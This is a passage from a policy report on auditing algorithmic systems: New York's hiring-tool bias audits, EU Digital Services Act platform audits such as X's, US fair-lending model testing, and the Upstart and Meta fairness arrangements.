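The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the publication of results. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or seek the help available from the city's technology office.

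The 17 are only potential violations, and the department declined to commit to investigating them all, so the true number is unknown. The gap is still striking because these companies should have been the easiest to check. The department took their names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review did not include employers that use a covered tool but publish nothing.

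The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. That reply is weak, because few complaints would get through a helpline that misdirected most of the test calls. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to fix how it handles complaints, train staff, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but the state auditors found that it did.

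Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned clients in November to expect more aggressive action from the department under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for about ten months and had more money and staff than before. He took over after the department had replied to the state auditors, so he may not feel bound by its refusals. But the warning covers all of the department's work, and hiring tools are a small part of it. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties.

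### Which premises failed

The evidence is strong against some of the seven premises and thin on others:

| Premise | Verdict in New York | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The measure captures the fairness that the law protects | Failed | The rules ignore job-relatedness, most protected traits and, for scores, the real cut-off |
| 2. The data represent the people affected | Failed in many audits | Missing group data, pooling and test data |
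| 3. The disclosures are true and complete | Completeness failed; truth mostly unchecked | Missing dates and jobs; auditors' accounts of unpublished audits |
| 4. The methods and access could have revealed a fault | Doubtful | No right of access to the tool; vendors controlled data |
| 5. The system examined is the one in use | Unknown | Reports seldom identify a version |
| 6. The auditor is able and willing to report what was found | Doubtful | Wide discretion and no licensing, but no proven case of a falsified audit |
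| 7. A bad finding leads to correction | Not required, and rarely visible | No pass mark; weak enforcement |

The conclusion about the first premise is the most secure because it follows from the rules and would hold even if every employer fully complied. The fifth premise is the hardest to judge. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to cover the same period as the year before. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of the tool, the applicants or the choice of data. On the sixth premise, the interviews show that auditors had ample opportunity to make their clients look good, but not how often they did so, and nobody has rechecked a random sample of these audits against the original records.

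### The case for the law

Supporters can fairly reply that almost none of this would be known without Local Law 144. Before it, outsiders had no right to see any employer's selection rates. The law created a partial public record that let researchers spot missing data, recycled results and impossible ratios. One interviewee called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that usually turns out badly but makes later ones better.

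The law also helped create a profession. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and interviewees described a wider market that included preparing clients for audits, advising them on repairs and certifying other auditors' work. Some auditors earn more from this advice than from the audits. The advice gives companies expertise they might not have sought otherwise, but an auditor that hopes to sell advice to a client has another reason not to upset that client.

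The law also seems to put pressure on employers and vendors. Some vendors published audits even though the law did not require them to. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results with the stages of grief, from insisting that the data must be wrong to accepting the problem. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The company that stopped using such tools in New York is an example, but its applicants benefited only if the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

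This defence justifies the law as an experiment more than as a protection for applicants. Nobody can tell from the record whether discrimination has fallen, because employers largely decide which audits the public sees. The easiest improvement would be to require every employer that uses scoring or ranking software to register it with the city and file the audit there, whatever weight the employer gives the score. The department could then see which employers had registered software without filing an audit, and could pick audits to recheck at random.

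Connecticut's new law on hiring tools borrows from New York's framework, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants the tool's trade name and the sources of its data, among other details, but it does not require a bias audit.

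## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Outsiders can identify a missing audit more easily among online platforms in the European Union than among New York employers, because the European Commission publishes a list of the services that need a yearly audit. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission can put a platform or search engine on the list once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had crossed this threshold. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* names the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX as services that published no audit in the 2025 round.

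### What Article 37 requires

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The audit covers most of the platform's duties under the act, such as handling complaints and protecting children. The auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance.

The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each duty. One negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion on a duty must explain why. If an opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of the act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform then has a month to report what it will do. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

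The platform must publish the audit report, its reply and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but regulators get the full text.

Four groups of duties concern algorithms, especially *recommender systems*, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees:

- **Ranking (Article 27).** The platform must explain in plain language the main factors that determine what it recommends.
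- **A feed without profiling (Article 38).** Each recommender system must have at least one option that doesn't use personal data to predict what the user wants.
- **Advertising archive (Article 39).** The public must be able to search all advertisements the platform has shown, until a year after each last appeared.
- **Systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35).** The platform must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

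### One duty in one report

In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting gave the social network X a favourable opinion on Article 38, which requires a recommendation option not based on profiling. FTI did not say what counts as an adequate option, for example whether users must be able to find it easily or whether X must remember their choice. Under the heading for its criterion, FTI instead listed the kinds of information it had used, such as public documents, written statements from X and interviews with staff. Almost the same list appears under unrelated duties, such as responding to a crisis.

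FTI began its tests with a workshop with X on the recommender systems, then reviewed technical documents. It cut back the further testing it had planned because the X employees it needed were not available. The account gives no sample size, so readers can't tell how many accounts, devices or countries FTI checked, if any. The published version also redacts the list of evidence.

The workshop revealed that "Conversations", the system that orders replies to posts, breached the requirement to offer an option without profiling. X added one on 9 August 2024, two weeks before the end of the year under audit. FTI saw the option working but had no time to test it, and wrote that it could not record reasonable assurance for that system. It nevertheless gave the opinion "positive with comments" and said it was satisfied that X met all the requirements. FTI mentioned a "relevant recommendation" in its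 explanation but wrote "No recommendation" in its conclusion. It reached no conclusion on the system that selects advertisements, because X had argued that the duty to offer an option without profiling might not apply there, and FTI did not consider that view unreasonable.

An auditor could easily have run a more convincing test by creating pairs of accounts in the same country, following the same people from both, and giving them different viewing histories. The auditor would then switch off profiling on both accounts and compare their feeds. If the feeds still differed in ways that matched the viewing histories, the option to switch off profiling would not be working.

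Auditors now have better criteria for this duty. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in September, platforms should present the options equally, not nudge users towards profiling, and respect their choice. They should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the option without profiling is on. Auditors can check the first three from a phone, but they need access to the platform's records to check the last.

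### Results since 2024

The best counts come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
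| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in 2024, probably because it includes the two reports that KPMG classifies as having no overall opinion.

Readers can learn little about a platform from the overall opinion. If an auditor examines 50 duties and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative opinion, about 95 per cent of platforms will receive at least one and therefore fail overall. In X's 2025 report, its new auditor, BDO, gave no negative opinion on any duty, but the overall opinion was negative because BDO could not examine ten duties. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

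Opinions on the duties about algorithms were much more favourable for disclosure than for risk:

| Duty, 2025 | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain ranking (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Feed without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Advertising archive (39.1) | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
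| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

In 2024, 22 per cent of opinions on the feed without profiling were negative, as were 22 per cent of those on the archive. Some of the improvement is probably real, since platforms had a year to respond to their first audits. But the percentages for single duties in the first table leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so an auditor who declines to judge a difficult duty improves the average. A new auditor or method can also change the figures. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025, perhaps partly because its 2025 auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article.

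*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the reports on 1 December, while platforms were still publishing them, and nobody has yet published comparable counts. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that verification would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

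### What the Commission found at X

On 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned the advertising archive. X argued that the archive had passed its audit. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) states that a positive audit opinion does not bind the Commission, and that FTI's audit report itself contained evidence of a breach.

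FTI had noticed two of the archive's faults. The law requires a tool that allows "multicriteria queries", but X's tool let users search for only one advertiser in one country at a time. Someone looking for scam advertisements would already have to know who had placed them. FTI called the results "overly challenging for the average user" and recommended allowing searches across several countries, but considered the archive compliant. The Commission agreed with FTI on the facts but held that such a limited tool defeats the law's purpose.

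The second fault concerned the API, a connection that lets researchers' software query the archive directly. When FTI tested it, the API returned an error message. X blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024. FTI's audit ran until 26 August, so FTI had time to repeat the test.

FTI missed the most serious fault, which was that many advertisements were missing from the archive. A researcher at the Complex Systems Institute in Paris had collected 31,362 advertisements shown to 151 users in France and looked for some of them in the archive. It contained 58 per cent of a random sample of 250, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the advertisements are treated as independent. In a second sample, from large advertisers, it contained 5,768 of 11,045, or 52 per cent. This figure falls to 47 per cent if it includes one advertiser whose advertisements were all missing.

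X objected that the study was small and covered only France. But even a small sample can show that a large share is missing, and the archive's search tool covered only one country at a time. As with a hiring log, finding what the archive omitted required a second source, here a record of what users had been shown.

| Duty | Auditor | Commission | Had the auditor seen the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
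| X: searchable archive | FTI, 2024: complies, but impractical | Breach | Yes, but did not treat it as a breach |
| X: archive available through an API | FTI, 2024: test failed | Breach | Yes, but still found the archive compliant |
| X: complete archive | FTI, 2024: complies | Breach; about half of sampled advertisements missing | No |
| X: no deceptive design | FTI, 2024: controls insufficient | Breach; "verified" checkmarks misled users | In part; its summary does not mention the checkmarks under this duty |
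| X: public data for researchers | FTI, 2024: summary does not discuss it | Breach | No sign of it in the summary |
| X: all of the above | BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Breach | Declined to judge |
| TikTok: systemic risks | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards programme | Declined to judge |

AliExpress may belong in the last group too. KPMG, its 2024 auditor, reached no conclusion on whether AliExpress met its risk duties, and the Commission later fined the platform €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

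The European Commission's *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024) announced the Commission's concerns about the archive on 12 July, more than six weeks before FTI finished its report, so FTI should have known about them. The Commission's decision had more force than FTI's recommendations. It required X to submit a plan within 90 working days for correcting the archive and researchers' access to data, according to EU Reporter (2025).

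### When auditors decline to conclude

The gaps in these audits follow advice from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In many cases, the group advises members not to give an opinion on a duty the Commission is investigating, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In 2024, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook because of Commission investigations, although it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully.

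Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this policy. His criticism is persuasive, because an auditor gives an opinion on the evidence available to it, even though somebody else might always know more. The policy also leaves the duties where regulators suspect a problem without an independent check.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) shows how much an audit can leave unassessed. Of 75 duties, BDO reached no conclusion on the ten under investigation. For another 14, it assessed only the design of X's procedures because the situation they cover had not arisen, which left 51. BDO said it could not reach a conclusion on the ten because it lacked documents setting out the Commission's reasons, but X had received the preliminary findings more than a year earlier and could presumably have shared them. BDO could also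 have tried the archive's search tool.

FTI had ignored the industry's policy. In 2024 it was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. Among other things, it found that X had not assessed the risks of limiting the reach of borderline posts instead of removing them. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

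Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. Albert has no direct evidence of X's motive, but by changing auditors X avoided a second set of critical opinions. The Commission could prevent this from happening again by telling auditors that they should still assess a duty when it is under investigation. It could also assure them that they will not be penalised for carefully reasoned conclusions based on the evidence they have, even if the Commission later disagrees.

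### Whose interpretation of the law

Many DSA duties use words such as "frequently" or "without undue delay", which an auditor has to interpret before testing anything. According to Holznagel, EY mostly copied the text of the law into its report on Facebook as the criterion, adding Facebook's own definition where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY was not to interpret the law. BDO likewise made X responsible for interpreting its duties and setting benchmarks.

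An auditor may check a platform against the auditor's own interpretation of the law. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of a feed not based on profiling. The auditor, EY, had never stated that this choice must last, and it did not report the platforms' behavior as a problem.

Auditors can partly defend their use of platforms' definitions, because the Commission's rules tell them to define criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks. If every audit firm interpreted the law for itself, two platforms with identical practices could also get different opinions. Holznagel accepts that inconsistency, arguing that open disagreement between auditors would help to settle what the law means. Publishing the platforms' definitions also has some value. Readers of the Facebook audit learned that Facebook treats seven violations in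 a year as "frequently" posting illegal content, and that the penalty starts with a 24-hour block.

More official guidance would reduce the problem without making each auditor act as a judge. In the 2026 reports, most companies compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. An auditor can now test a platform against those guidelines as well as the platform's own policy.

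### Auditing a company's account of its own risks

The duty to assess systemic risks is the hardest to audit, because the auditor has to judge the platform's own assessment. Albert found that most auditors in the first round checked only whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. EY inspected YouTube's scoring criteria and thresholds for risks, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned them or assessed the risks itself.

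EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain bias. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Uncertainty about how an algorithm behaves is a reason to test it, and the DSA gives auditors access to the data they need. But the Commission's detailed rules require tests only where the auditor has reasonable doubts after other checks. Holznagel argues that existing research and press reports about recommender systems should be enough to raise such doubts.

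Auditing these risks is difficult because nobody has defined how much harm to public debate or mental health is too much. But auditors could measure some risks directly, and Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods for doing so. For example, an auditor could set up accounts registered as 14-year-olds, record the videos recommended to them over a month, and have two people independently judge whether each video in a random sample promotes self-harm. The auditor could then compare the share that does with the platform's own estimate.

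According to Scott and Jahangir, X's 2026 risk assessment acknowledges that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as content made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating the risk that X's own chatbot, Grok, generated such images. An auditor can confirm that X's assessment covers the subject by reading it, but would have to test Grok to find out whether X has described the risk correctly.

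## Fairness testing in lending and under court settlements

US bank examiners can demand a lender's data, check its fairness tests and tell it to correct weaknesses, even if nobody has complained. Few regulators of other AI systems have or use such powers. Under separate agreements, Meta and the lending platform Upstart also opened their own systems to outside testers for several years.

### How banks test their models

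The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit. Both forbid lenders to treat people differently because of traits such as race or sex. For decades, federal regulators also applied the disparate impact test under both laws. The duties apply to lenders but not to companies that only sell them credit scores.

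*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed account of how lenders carry out these duties. It is based on interviews of up to an hour each with 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators, out of more than 100 people approached. None of the 35 came from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and people describing their own compliance work may make it sound better than it is.

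All the interviewees at lenders covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. A typical review has four stages:

1. The team rates the model's risk. Models that approve or price loans get the closest review.
2. It checks each input and removes protected traits and close stand-ins for them. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs.
3. It compares outcomes between groups, usually with inferred race.
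4. If the disparity is large, it searches for a less discriminatory model that predicts nearly as well.

Most lenders search for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees thought this no longer works for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs can supply much of the same information. A few lenders train thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the original's. They use data on race only to compare finished models, so the chosen model is not trained on it.

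### A search with three candidates

Suppose a bank tests three models on 10,000 past loans and on applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people.

| | Model A (in use) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past loans predicted correctly | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| White applicants approved | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Black applicants approved | 450 | 500 | 550 |
| Black rate ÷ white rate | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

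Model C has the best approval ratio but makes 190 more mistakes than Model A on the past loans. Model B makes only 30 more than A. The bank could check in two ways whether B predicts as well as A.

The first is to ask how much A's accuracy would vary between samples. Its standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so A could easily have scored 87.7 per cent on a different 10,000 loans. By this standard, B's accuracy is within A's normal range.

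The second way is to compare the models loan by loan. Suppose model A alone was right about 80 loans and model B alone was right about 50. McNemar's test gives (|80 − 50| − 1)² ÷ 130, or about 6.5. That is above 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, so B is measurably worse.

Both calculations are correct. The bank still has to judge whether 30 extra mistakes in 10,000 loans justify rejecting a model that would approve 50 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. It also has repayment records only for the people it lent to, so it can't tell how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

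Regulators never set a figure for an acceptable loss of accuracy. In their official commentary, they wrote only that a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact.

### What made lenders change their models

Interviewees said examinations drove their work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said, "we go through fair lending exams all the time". Examiners expected a documented search for fairer models, so teams carried one out and kept the records. Teams also used other lenders' settlements to argue for higher standards at their own companies.

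Examinations were better at getting lenders to test than at getting them to adopt fairer models. Executives decided whether to adopt them, and some would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another objected that lenders might let a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

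Many lenders also kept data on race away from the people who built the models, for fear of using race unlawfully. At one lender, modellers could not see the test results and learned only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it. Another lender often skipped statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data, because its staff were confident they could justify the results.

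Black and colleagues provide good evidence that supervision makes lenders test for fairness. They did not measure how far disparities fell, so the study can't show how much borrowers gained.

### What federal regulators require now

Federal regulators have since largely withdrawn the system described in the interviews. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told staff not to pursue bias cases that rested only on statistics. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop checking for disparate impact.

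The CFPB then removed the "effects test", its version of disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

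Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected trait and must still tell applicants why they were rejected. But the CFPB no longer requires them to justify a low approval ratio or look for a fairer model. It has also dropped loan pricing and reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders will have to report, which will make disparities in those loans harder to explain.

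The rule does not amend ECOA itself, which courts have consistently read as covering disparate impact, according to Black and colleagues. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn the CFPB's changes on 29 October 2026, in the second such suit.

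Some states are trying to fill the gap. Fourteen attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

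That objection is strong against a lender that sets a lower cut-off for one race. It is weaker against a lender that picks model B over model A, because neither model uses an applicant's race. But the lender would still be choosing B partly for its racial effects.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a platform that approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors, using a model that considers unconventional data, including applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged people more if they had attended certain colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

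The monitor ran its tests under an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), not a court order. It chose the tests after consulting all three parties, and it also had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that predicted equally well.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that Upstart approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the monitor's threshold for further investigation. Gaps for women and Hispanic applicants were smaller. The public report leaves out the exact ratios. The monitor did not control for creditworthiness, so the finding does not show that Upstart broke the law.

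The monitor then trained many alternatives with different inputs and settings, and focused on two:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's confidential scale | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

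The monitor was willing to accept up to 10 points of extra error, which was one standard error of the existing model's average. It would probably have recommended Model 2, which was just as good at predicting default, but Upstart had already updated its model. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

The profit figures are uncertain because they assume Upstart's existing model predicted perfectly, when it actually overpredicted defaults. Some of the people it rejected would therefore have been profitable customers. In a separate experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This suggests small differences in testing may not last, but the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's inputs, which weakens the result.

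Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations. Upstart agreed to test for disparate impact before every update and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when a fairer model predicts well enough, and the monitorship ended without agreement on this point.

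The monitor had checked whether the alternative performed within the existing model's normal range, the first of the two checks in the invented example. Upstart insisted on the second, a direct comparison of the two models. The monitor warned that if a fairer model must perform exactly as well as the existing one, lenders will rarely adopt one, and testing could become "window-dressing".

Upstart is right that a direct comparison is better at detecting a difference, because it tests both models on the same borrowers. But with enough data, even a trivial loss of accuracy becomes statistically significant. The monitor's standard is also flawed, because the loss it tolerates depends on how much data the test uses. When the monitor applied its method to 15 test samples, as Upstart did, instead of five, the tolerance shrank from 10 points to about 5. A lender with less data would have to accept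 a larger loss for no good reason.

It would be better to set the acceptable loss, in money or accuracy, before the search begins. Some lenders already do this, using the same limit on deterioration that they use to decide when to rebuild a model.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Someone who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as adults in a certain area. Meta's software then decides which of those people see the advertisement. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that this software relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits. A court approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

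Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and built the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement runs, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the eligible audience. It then tries to narrow the difference, or "variance", by adjusting the advertisement's bids in later auctions for space on users' screens. For example, if women are 50 per cent of the eligible audience but 65 per cent of the people who have seen the advertisement, the variance is 15 per cent.

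The Justice Department and Meta agreed in January 2023 on targets to be met in stages. By the end of that year, the variance had to be no more than 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0 per cent when measured by estimated race.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. For the first, Guidehouse itself calculated the variance for each housing advertisement. In a later report, it wrote that it had "verified compliance" by checking how Meta sampled the eligible audience, inferred race, counted views and calculated the results. These outside checks are much stronger evidence than a company's own totals. Measuring each advertisement separately also stops opposite biases from cancelling out, as they can in pooled figures.

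The targets still left a good deal out:

- **Choice of audience.** If an advertiser chose an area with few Black residents, Meta could match the eligible audience perfectly and still show the advertisement to hardly any Black people. The settlement did bar targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected traits.
- **Small groups.** If Black users were 12 per cent of the eligible audience and 4 per cent of the actual one, the variance could be only 8 per cent. The advertisement would meet the target even though Black users saw it at a third of the expected rate.
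- **Other traits.** The lawsuit also concerned religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets covered only sex and race.
- **Housing itself.** Nobody measured who applied for the homes or got them.

### Whether other laws could require the same

| | New York hiring audits | Bank examinations before 2025 | Upstart monitorship | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tests? | City rules and the auditor | Bank, with examiners checking | Monitor | Justice Department and Meta |
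| Could outsiders check the underlying data? | Only what employers and vendors supplied | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Yes |
| Did anyone look for a fairer system? | Not required | Examiners expected it | Yes | Meta had to build one |
| Could anyone compel a change? | Not under the audit law | Regulators | No | Court |
| What could the public see? | Impact ratios | Almost nothing | Methods and some results | Targets and reviewer's reports |

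Examinations are the easiest of these arrangements to extend, because one agency can review many companies with the same staff and methods. The Upstart monitorship took three firms more than three years, and measures to protect confidential data made its testing much slower than similar work done inside a company or by a regulator. Meta's system required a lawsuit, new software and a court to enforce the targets, which is realistic only for very large companies.

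Reviewing a hiring tool would cost a state agency roughly $72,000 per vendor if two specialists worked on it for six weeks at $150 an hour each. Fifty reviews a year would cost $3.6 million, nearly 80 times what Colorado set aside for the first year of its new act. The cost per applicant would still be small. The study of pymetrics covered about 4.2 million applications over four years, so a yearly review of that vendor would have cost about 7 cents per application.

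Searching for a fairer model is harder in hiring than in lending. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, whereas an employer usually has only supervisors' ratings. If those ratings are biased, a fairer model may appear less accurate only because it disagrees with them. A law could still require vendors to search for fairer models, but examiners would have to check the ratings as well as the models.

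Examinations also depend on which government is in power, as the changes since 2025 show. A legislature could make the system harder to abandon by writing the duty to search for fairer models into law and letting applicants enforce it. It could also require companies to publish approval ratios and to record each fairer model they rejected, its accuracy, and why they rejected it. Companies that already compare many models would have most of this information, and applicants challenging a decision could ask a court to order companies to release it.
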